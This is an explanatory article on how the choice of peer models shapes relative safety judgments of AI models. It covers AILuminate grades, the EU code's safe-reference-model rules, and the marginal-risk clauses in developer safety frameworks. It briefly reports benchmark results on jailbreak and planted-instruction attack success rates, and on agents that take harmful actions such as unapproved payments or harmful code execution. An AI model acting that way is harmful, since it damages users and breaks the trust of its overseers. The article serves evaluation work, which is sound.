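# Choosing Peer Groups for Comparing the Safety of AI Models

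## What it means to call a model unusually risky

In AI safety evaluation, a peer group is the set of models against which an evaluator judges one model's safety result. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software. Evaluators typically test a model's safety by sending it a fixed list of prompts that invite harmful replies and counting how often it gives one. Companies, regulators and researchers use these counts when deciding what to release, buy or restrict.

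Calling a model "unusually risky" is a relative safety judgment, a claim that it is riskier than its peers. This is different from saying that it is unsafe by a fixed standard. If a model gives harmful replies to 12% of the prompts in a test, whether that is unusual depends on which other models it is compared with. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) scored 24 well-known models on five safety tests. Its list mixed large models with small ones, and models that anyone can download with models available only as a paid service. A model near the bottom of that list could be in the middle of a list of models its own size.

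### The four parts of a relative judgment

A relative safety judgment has four parts: the model version tested, the measure, the peer group, and the limit beyond which the evaluator flags a model as unusually risky. Changing any of them can change the judgment.

The version matters because one product name can cover several models. Kaiyom and colleagues ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet safest of their 24 models, but warned that the result applied to the version of 20 June 2024, not the newer one of 22 October. The version date is not enough for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 scientists and officials discussed at a meeting in May 2026, recommends that evaluators also document the environment, the task and the success criteria, because the result may depend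 heavily on the set-up.

A common measure is the violation rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives a response that breaks the test's safety standard. In *AILUMINATE*, a benchmark (standardised test) from the nonprofit MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a model that gives 30 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts has a violation rate of 3%. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to do what it should refuse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, and found success rates of about 10% against GPT-4o and 69% against Llama 3.3 70B.

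The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the HELM Safety results, GPT-4 Turbo scored better than GPT-4o mini on plain harmful requests (0.898 against 0.849, where 1 is harmless) but worse when the requests were adversarial (0.602 against 0.765). Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on three agent-safety tests. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first at not completing harmful tasks, second from last at resisting planted instructions, and last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. They conclude that anyone who reports a safety score should also report what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were compared.

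A peer group can be a list of models, summarised by a median, or a single reference model. AILuminate, by Ghosh and colleagues, uses a reference. It takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), and adopts the worse of their two scores as the reference. It then divides the violation rate of every other system, whatever its size, by the reference's rate.

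The limit determines how that ratio is judged. AILuminate grades a model Good if its ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair if it is at least 1.5 but below 3, and Poor if it is 3 or more. These cut-offs are conventions. A model's behaviour doesn't change abruptly at 1.5 times the reference, and a developer whose model scores 1.6 has reason to ask how reliable the number is.

### Terms for describing and grouping models

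Evaluators usually build a peer group from models that share some property, such as size, which they measure by counting parameters. Total parameters are all the numbers a model has learned, and active parameters are the ones it uses to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The two counts are equal in many models, but a model with 400 billion total parameters might use only 20 billion of them for any one token. That model is large by total parameters but fairly small by active parameters.

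Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by drafters of the accompanying code of practice.

Size became the default grouping because developers often publish a parameter count, a single number that is easy to sort by. Larger models also need more expensive hardware to run, so people with a given budget compare models of similar size anyway. However, size predicts safety poorly across model families.

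A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, as with Meta's Llama models, and closed-weight if people can use it only through the provider's service, as with Anthropic's Claude. A developer can later open a closed model by publishing its weights, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that this can't be undone.

Deployment mode is the form in which someone tests or uses a model: bare weights, a provider's interface, or a full product with filters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the public results page for AILuminate, lists Ministral 8B twice, once through the provider's interface and once with output moderation. It tells readers to look at the grade for the configuration they will use.

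The two Ministral entries differ in their safeguards, which come at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model, such as declining to help with a weapon. System-level safeguards are filters or monitors around the model, such as a second program that blocks a harmful answer before the user sees it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of the leading closed-weight models often combine training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. A safety test run through their interface may therefore measure several safeguards at once.

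A capability score is a single number that summarises a model's performance on tests of ability rather than safety. Wang and colleagues calculated theirs by standardising and averaging results from two question sets: MMLU, which covers general academic knowledge, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 prompts and 120 of the responses break the safety standard, a violation rate of 12%. The evaluator flags any model whose violation rate is more than 1.5 times the median rate of its peers, excluding the model itself. The evaluator tries two peer groups of five models each.

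| Peer group (invented) | Peers' violation rates | Median | Limit (1.5 × median) | Model's rate ÷ median | Verdict at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of similar size | 4%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 15% | 7% | 10.5% | 1.71 | Flagged |
| Other open-weight models | 5%, 8%, 10%, 14%, 20% | 10% | 15% | 1.20 | Passes |

The model, the prompts and the rule are the same in both rows. Since 12% divided by 1.5 is 8%, the model gets a flag against any group whose median is below 8% and passes against every other group. Replacing just one model in the size group can remove the flag. If the evaluator replaces the 4% model with one that has a rate of 20%, the median rises from 7% to 9% and the limit rises to 13.5%, which is above the model's 12%.

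Both verdicts are calculated correctly, but they are answers to different questions. If a report gives only the word "flagged", the reader can't tell which question the evaluator asked.

### Relative and absolute judgments

An absolute judgment compares a model with a fixed standard rather than with its peers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the best-known kind. In their safety frameworks, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. They then test whether a new model has any of these abilities, and the result doesn't depend on whether rival models have them too. AILuminate's grades are all relative except the highest, Excellent, which a system earns only with a violation rate of 0.1% or less.

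The relative judgment is often more useful to someone choosing among the models on the market. It is also less affected by evaluator bias. Ghosh and colleagues report that their automated evaluator tends to label safe responses as unsafe, which inflates the violation rates. The same bias inflates the reference's rate, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio. With an absolute limit, the error remains, and a model can fail a fixed standard that it actually meets.

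A relative judgment doesn't show whether the peer group as a whole is acceptable. MLCommons says that a good grade on its own scale indicates risk as low as the reference's or lower, "not that it is risk free". Suppose the reference breaks the standard on 10% of prompts. A system that does so on 12% has a ratio of 1.2 and gets a Good, despite giving 120 bad responses per thousand. If the reference's rate is instead 0.2%, a system at 0.7% has a ratio of 3.5 and gets a Poor, even though it gives only seven bad responses per thousand. Someone choosing between the two systems by grade alone would pick the one that breaks the standard more often.

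Ratios also become unstable when the peers do very well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists results for 81 models on 100 overtly harmful requests and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. If the median peer fails once on a test of that length, a model that fails twice has double the median failure rate, and the 1.5 rule flags it because of a single extra response.

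Ghosh and colleagues also expect their reference to improve over time and raise the general expectation with it, so an unchanged model could drop from Good to Fair. That may be fine for a buyer who wants the best available model, but it is awkward for a regulator who has to treat this year's applicant and last year's alike.

Absolute judgments have a weakness too, because the fixed standard needs a justification and the test has to be good enough to apply it. Kaiyom and colleagues write that their results cannot designate any model as safe, because the tests do not cover every risk. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that a model could behave worse than the worst behaviour found in an assessment. A violation rate below 0.1% applies only to the prompts tested and the kind of user they represent. Ghosh and colleagues write that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially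 higher rate.

Some assessments use both kinds of judgment. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes developers comparing a new model with previously evaluated ones to infer its relative risk, for instance by checking whether it scores consistently lower on biology tests. This shortcut is sensible and saves work, provided the older models were assessed correctly.

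### What goes into a safety score

Even with the four parts fixed, a safety score can mix what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards described above guard it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a propensity as a systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour, such as flattering the user or taking risks. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice also tells providers to look for sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities.

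The mixing is clearest in agents that operate phones. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues collected 700 moments at which the next tap could do harm, such as paying for a subscription that the user never approved. They sorted each model's next action into safe, unsafe, or useless, where useless meant an irrelevant tap or a malformed command. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, so by the ordinary standard it was harmless 90.5% of the time, slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.6%. But Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases, while AutoGLM chose it in 19.0% and took a useless action in the remaining 71.5%.

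An evaluator who flagged models by unsafe actions alone would rate AutoGLM as the safer of the two, but it might take more unsafe actions once its developer improves it. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek-V3 failed to find a workable path in 26.1% of cases and its successor V3.2 in only 13.8%, while the rate of harmful execution rose from 72.4% to 79.6%. *SABER* suggests that a model that gets further with its tasks has more chances to do damage. Ghosh and colleagues found the same problem in a pilot test with images, where some open systems looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request.

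It also casts some doubt on Llama 3.1 8B's first place in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. They used *AgentHarm* (2024), which gives an agent credit for each part of a harmful task that it completes, and subtracted the average from one to get a safety score. A model can therefore get a high safety score either by refusing harmful tasks or by trying them and failing. AgentHarm also records refusals separately, along with the harm score on runs without a refusal, so an evaluator with those figures can check which of the two explains a model's score.

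Multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability does not solve the problem. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does this to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability, and measures ability on harmless questions from related fields. Suppose one model answers 80% of dangerous questions and has an ability score of 30%, while another answers 30% and has an ability score of 80%. Both get 24%, but the second is more worrying if someone finds a way around its refusals, and the first will become more dangerous as its ability improves.

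It is better to measure a model's propensities, capabilities and safeguards separately. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues study propensities with deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer is unlikely to come from lack of ability. For capability, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends testing a model at its most powerful, typically before the developer adds safety guardrails, and evaluating the safeguards separately. Outside evaluators seldom have access to that earlier version of a closed-weight model. They can usually test only the finished product, where a low violation rate may come from good judgment, weak ability or a strong filter.

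## Starting from the decision the comparison will inform

People ask for a relative safety judgment because they have a decision to make, and that decision largely determines the peer group. The group depends on what the decision-maker will do if they decide against the model. A buyer who rejects one model will use another, so the peers are the models the buyer might use instead. Size, openness and the other properties defined above then help identify those models.

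### Five users and their groups

If a hospital wants a model to summarise patient letters and can't let the letters leave its own servers, its peer group is the models that it can run on those servers and that summarise letters well enough. The group must include the model the hospital uses now or, if it has none, the one it would otherwise buy. Including models too weak for the work would make the comparison misleading, because a few models like AutoGLM 9B, which avoided harm mostly by doing nothing useful, could make every competent candidate look risky.

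A developer deciding whether to release a model is choosing between letting people use it and leaving them with what they already have. The peer group must include the developer's own current model, because most customers will keep using it if the new one isn't released. For deliberate misuse, the group should also include the most helpful model that a malicious person can already get. Including a rival's model that only vetted customers can use would be misleading, because even if it is as dangerous as the new model, the people the developer is worried about don't have it.

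A regulator exempts a provider from some checks because the provider's new model is no riskier than one that has passed them. The peer group can therefore be a single model, but the regulator must have seen that model's full assessment. The average model on the market would be a misleading comparison because its risk may be unacceptable, and AILuminate's reference has the same problem for this purpose.

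When a consumer agency warns the public about a chatbot, it wants people to stop using it, and most of them will switch to another chatbot. The peer group must therefore include the most popular alternative, tested with the filters that ordinary users get. If the agency warns people off a product with a violation rate of 4% and they move to one with 6%, the warning has made things worse. Comparing the chatbot with an open-weight model that hobbyists run without filters would be misleading, because almost any product looks safe next to it.

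A researcher who is tracking progress, rather than choosing between models, needs models from different years that took the same test under the same conditions. At least one old model must also take the current version of the test, to show whether the test has become harder. Including kinds of models that earlier lists left out would make the comparison misleading. Suppose ten large models had an average failure rate of 10% last year and their ten successors average 8% this year. If the researcher also adds ten small models that average 16%, this year's average becomes 12%, and the field seems to have got worse although the successors improved.

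### The EU's rules for a reference model

The European Union has set out the regulator's comparison in detail. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by training compute. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a provider that signs the code to carry out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the market. The provider identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. Every assessment has to cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

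Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces this work for a model that is no riskier than one already accepted. The accepted model is the "safe reference model", and the new one is a "similarly safe or safer model". Providers apply both labels separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for a label on manipulation risk but not on cyberattack risk.

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

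- *History.* Either the model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its provider has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules.
- *Visibility.* The provider making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (what the model has access to, such as tools).
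- *No contrary evidence.* There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- *Scenarios.* After identifying the risks, the provider foresees no way for the new model to cause harm that is materially different from the reference's.
- *Benchmarks.* The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that adds no material risk. A lower score counts in the model's favour because the benchmarks serve here as tests of ability.
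- *Characteristics.* The provider knows of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

A model that qualifies frees its provider from several duties.

| Duty | Ordinary rule | With the status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the provider searches and finds none | Not required for that risk |
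| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Regular reports | The provider updates the AI Office at least every six months on its most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the model's report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
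| Public summary of the company's safety framework | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

The provider must still send the AI Office a report on the model and justify in it how both models meet their conditions. It must also update the report if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

Providers must add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and gaps in what they know about the reference model. The chapter gives no figure for the margin, but it could need to be roughly 8 percentage points on a 200-question benchmark. If both models get 60% right, and we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the new model could be 8 points better and still score the same by chance. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable,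 a provider would need it to score about 52%, or would need a much longer test. The benchmark condition accepts equal scores, so it isn't clear how wide a margin the AI Office would expect.

A reference can also lose its status, for instance if someone finds a reliable way around its safeguards and its risks no longer look acceptable. The provider then has six months either to find another reference or to apply the whole chapter to the model that depended on it, including every part of the assessment it had skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the provider to withdraw the model in the meantime, but other clauses may require earlier action. The provider may have to update the model's report after a serious incident involving the reference, and if it finds a model's risks unacceptable, it has to act on them, if necessary by taking that model off the market.

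### How well the rules hold up

Old models meet the history condition most easily. The drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as advanced models on the EU market when the code appeared. All three meet the condition by date alone, although nobody had assessed them under the code. Without such a date rule, no model could have been a reference on the first day. The rule matters less each year because the newest frontier models are far more capable than those three and so fail the benchmark condition. It mostly helps providers of smaller and cheaper models.

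The visibility condition is easiest to meet for a provider's own models. Samwald and colleagues assume that a provider has enough visibility into these, but into another company's model only if it has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters. That rules out nearly every closed-weight rival, and may also rule out open-weight models whose developers have disclosed little besides the weights. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains that the clause is aimed at a company that trains several sibling models, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

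This disadvantages a company with only one model, which has nothing to compare it with and must do the full assessment. But it stops a provider from choosing whichever rival makes its own model look good. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable at present. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes biological risk evaluations as difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

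A more serious weakness of the benchmark condition is that equal scores don't show equal safeguards. Suppose two sibling models score 40% on a test of biological knowledge, but one refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the other refuses 60%. They meet the benchmark condition, and only the characteristics condition can detect the difference. Siblings can differ in safety, as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did in the HELM Safety results.

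The characteristics condition covers only known differences, and a provider that has barely tested the smaller model's refusals may not know of any. The safety margin should count against such a provider, and the AI Office can question its justification. But the status exempts the provider from outside testing, which is one of the more likely ways to find a hidden difference. An evaluator who borrows this rule should also test both models' safeguards directly.

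It is also unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. A reference not covered by the date rule must have completed the full assessment, which suggests that such a model can't be used. If the AI Office allowed it, a series of minor gains in capability could add up to a large one.

The AI Office could settle such points. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office may issue guidance on the code and will review the code at least every two years. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets a different part of the chapter, on who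 within a company is responsible for managing risk.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official guidance on Appendix 2, and no provider seems to have said publicly that it relies on the appendix. This is only weak evidence that none does, because providers send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary if their model qualifies.

### Marginal risk

The same chapter contains a much simpler comparison. Providers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Nobody has to show that the downloadable model is safe. This decision turns on what a thief would gain, and there is little to gain from stealing something worse than what is free. (The clause doesn't specify which capabilities count, and a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger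 in biology.)

The exemption is based on marginal risk, the added risk compared with what is already available. For a release decision, this is the risk if the new model is released minus the risk if it isn't, with rivals' models available in both cases.

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which dangerous requests it helps with, as well as how many. Suppose the models already available help with 10% of a set of dangerous requests, and a new model helps with 8%. Someone with bad intentions can try every model, so the new one adds nothing if the others already help with the same requests, but raises the share for which help is available from 10% to 18% if there is no overlap. An evaluator therefore has to check which requests each model helps with. The release might even reduce accidental harm if ordinary users switch from a model with a 10% violation rate to one with 8%.

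### Clauses that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written marginal risk into their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds.

A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The older framework remains in use alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote more recently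 to meet legal requirements.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

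The policy has special rules for cases in which Anthropic thinks the absolute risk from the industry's systems is high but justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. Its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

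Other clauses make Anthropic's requirements stricter when rivals are careful. They apply to models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it commits to delay until it can make such an argument itself, but only while it has a significant lead.

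### Pointing to the least careful peer

One objection to clauses like these is that each firm can excuse itself by pointing to the least careful one. Suppose two firms' models help with 1% of dangerous requests and a third firm's model helps with 20%. Either careful firm could argue that raising its rate to 15% adds little risk, because anyone can already get help from the third model, and that 15% is still more protective than 20%. If both do this and the third firm then repairs its model, two models at 15% remain, and each is part of the baseline against which the other firm measures its marginal risk. As thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, "Reality does not grade on a curve." The victims of an attack are no better off because the firm responsible was slightly more careful than the worst in the industry.

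Anthropic replies that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If only one pauses, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one for loosening the filters on a model already on sale, because a firm that keeps them seldom loses its place at the frontier.

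OpenAI addresses this in its conditions, which require it to stay more protective than the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom". That prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful firm, but it could still end up only slightly more careful than that firm. The condition on overall risk is stronger, provided the firm counts how other careful firms might respond, because a firm that considers only its own change will nearly always find the effect on overall risk small.

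Both frameworks also depend on knowing how good a rival's safeguards are. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. Regulators have a similar problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has to work with safety definitions that providers partly set themselves and that are hard to compare. Under Appendix 2, a provider can't use a rival for comparison if it knows little about that rival or has reason to think the rival's risks are unacceptable, whereas OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's safeguards are poor.

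The firms also judge the safety of their own models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until then, a firm that relies on marginal risk can at least publish the absolute risk next to it. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. In the example above, customers would then learn both that the firm's model helps with 15% of dangerous requests and that a rival's helps with 20%.

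## Grouping by size: parameters and training compute

Evaluators who need peers quickly usually sort models by size. AILuminate grades models against a reference that must have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Its published grades show how much safety varies among models of the same size.

### A yardstick made from small models

In the table below, the ratio is a system's violation rate divided by the reference's, and the last column shows what each grade means when the reference fails on 15.4% of prompts.

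| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference's is 15.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less, whatever the ratio | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

The 15.4% comes from the grading scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of how well 39 unnamed systems resist adversarial prompts. The scale's cut-offs of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system that fails on 20% of prompts has a ratio of 1.30 and gets a Good, while one that fails on 25% has a ratio of 1.62 and gets a Fair.

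MLCommons uses small open-weight models as a reference because so many people can get them. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the reference to be both well tuned for safety and widely available. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 15 billion parameters takes up 30 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single high-end graphics card. A company whose product does worse than a model people can run on one machine should have to explain why. The 15-billion-parameter limit is therefore a test of availability and does not depend on small models being equally safe. The limit dates back to the proof of concept that MLCommons released in April 2024, which AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes.

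MLCommons says the current release is v1.0 for ordinary safety prompts, though its FAQ calls the suite v1.1, and that the adversarial test is still a v0.5 draft. The results pages define the reference without naming the two models behind it, but the English grades narrow down the candidates. The reference always gets a Good because its ratio to itself is 1. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, got a Very Good, so it must be the best of the small models and the reference must be the second best, probably Llama 3.1 8B or Phi 3.5 Mini.

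MLCommons's use of the second-best model as the reference makes a big difference to the grades. Gemma's violation rate is at most half the reference's, so if Gemma were the reference, every ratio would at least double. The current reference model would then have a ratio of 2 or more and get a Fair at best.

In MLCommons's English results for 15 systems, mostly from 2024, a model's developer was a better guide to its grade than its size was. Four of the systems have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and without added moderation they got four different grades: Gemma 2 9B got Very Good, Llama 3.1 8B Good, Ministral 8B Fair and OLMo 7B Poor. Models from the same developer got much more similar grades. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times larger than the 8B version, also got Good, and Mistral Large got Fair, as Ministral 8B did.

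There are two reasons for caution. Ghosh and colleagues included OLMo as a control because it was older and less optimised for safety, so its Poor grade was expected. The grades also cover wide bands, and two systems graded Good can differ almost threefold in their violation rates. Llama 3.1 405B may well be safer than the smaller Llama model by a margin that the grades don't show.

### What happens when the reference changes

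Suppose that a system fails on 20% of prompts in every release of the test, and that MLCommons updates the reference as better small models appear.

| Reference's violation rate | System's ratio | System's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 1.30 | Good |
| 10% (invented) | 2.00 | Fair |
| 6% (invented) | 3.33 | Poor |

The unchanged system falls two grades, but leaving the reference at 15.4% would make the grades too lenient. Once most systems fail on about 6% of prompts, they would all get a Very Good, and so would a weaker system that fails on 7.5%. A buyer could no longer use the grades to choose among them.

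A new release can also bring new prompts. If these are harder and every model fails twice as often, the ratios stay the same as long as the reference model hasn't changed, which is an advantage of using ratios. But if MLCommons changes the prompts and the reference together, readers can't tell which one changed a grade. The simplest remedy is to run the old reference on the new prompts too and publish both references' violation rates.

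Using the same cut-offs for different tests can help show where systems are less safe. MLCommons graded the 39 systems on both plain and adversarial prompts, apparently with the same cut-offs, and 35 of them got a lower grade on the adversarial prompts. If each test had used its own reference, many of those drops would probably have disappeared, because the small models in the reference would also have done worse on adversarial prompts.

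MLCommons handles updates mainly through labelling. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, every official score belongs to a particular release. Ghosh and colleagues add that anyone who publishes results from a deprecated version must state that they are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". This should stop a developer from advertising an old "Good" grade for years. It doesn't help someone find out whether models are getting safer, because that requires the violation rates.

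References also differ between languages. In the French results, MLCommons gave Gemma 2 9B a Good, one grade lower than in English, and gave Mistral Large with output moderation a Very Good, one grade higher. The grades alone aren't enough to explain Gemma's drop. Gemma may be less safe in French, or it may have done just as well as in English while the second-best small model did better, which would raise Gemma's ratio above 0.5.

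The reference is very weak in a Chinese demonstration version of the test, which has anonymous results. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* imply that the reference failed on 32% to 60% of prompts, depending on the type of harm. For nine of the 12 types, three times the reference's failure rate is more than 100%, so a system could fail on every prompt without getting a Poor. On indiscriminate weapons, a system could fail on 89% of prompts and still get a Good.

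MLCommons rated 13 of the 15 Chinese-language systems Good or Very Good overall, and none Poor. These results came from an unfinished demo, and some of the failures may have been errors by the automated evaluator. But MLCommons describes Good as the minimum acceptable level of safety given the state of the art, which doesn't fit a scale with such a weak reference. An evaluator who uses small models as a reference should publish their violation rate, so that readers can judge whether matching it is an achievement.

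### Attack success rates in models of different sizes

The AILuminate grades are too coarse to show a moderate effect of size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) provides finer measurements for twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests in an adversarial form. The table leaves out two Gemini models because Google doesn't publish their sizes.

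| Model | Parameters | How it ran | Attack success, plain | Attack success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | Locally | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | Locally | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Hosted | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | Locally | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | Locally | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | Hosted | 3.4% | 17.4% |
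| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | Locally | 16.8% | 65.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | Locally | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | Hosted | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Hosted | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Larger models resisted attacks much better in both the Qwen and Llama families, but size wasn't the only difference between the models. Pal ran those below 8 billion parameters on a free cloud computer, compressed to 4-bit form (about a quarter of their usual size), and used hosting services for the larger ones. Compression can change how often a model refuses, and a hosting service may add its own filters or use different settings for choosing each word. The Llama models also came from different generations, with the small ones from version 3.2 and the large one from 3.1.

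The adversarial rate drops most where the hosting changes. It drops by 39 points between the 7B and 72B Qwen models, and by 36 between the 3B and 70B Llama models. Between models that ran the same way, it drops less, by 20 points from the 0.5B to the 7B Qwen and by 12 from the 1B to the 3B Llama. The 20-point drop is also uncertain, because the smallest Qwen model often gave incoherent replies. If all of these replies count as failed attacks, the two local Qwen models are almost level, at 39.7% and 38.9%.

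Pal acknowledges the problem and writes that the decisive control would be to run one model both ways, which the study didn't do. Size probably helps within these families, since a gap of nearly 40 points is large for compression and hosting alone to produce, but it's impossible to tell from these figures how much.

The evidence that size is misleading across families is stronger, because it comes from models that Pal compressed and ran locally. Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B had adversarial rates of 25.4%, 53.8% and 65.2%. That is a spread of 40 points among models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, about as wide as the gap between the 7B and 72B Qwen models. The comparison isn't perfect, because Phi always picked the most likely next word while Llama chose with some randomness. Pal also considers Phi's lead the least stable result, because it depends partly on how incoherent replies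 are scored. But even on the harshest scoring, Phi's rate is 16.2%, less than half the 3B Llama's 36.4%.

Mixtral-8x7B is the exception among the large models. Its rate was 41.0%, more than double that of Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen2.5-72B, even though Pal accessed all three through the same hosting service. It was also the oldest model in the study, and developers have since put more work into safety training. Grouping these models by size alone would therefore have mixed models with older and newer safety training.

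### What other studies found

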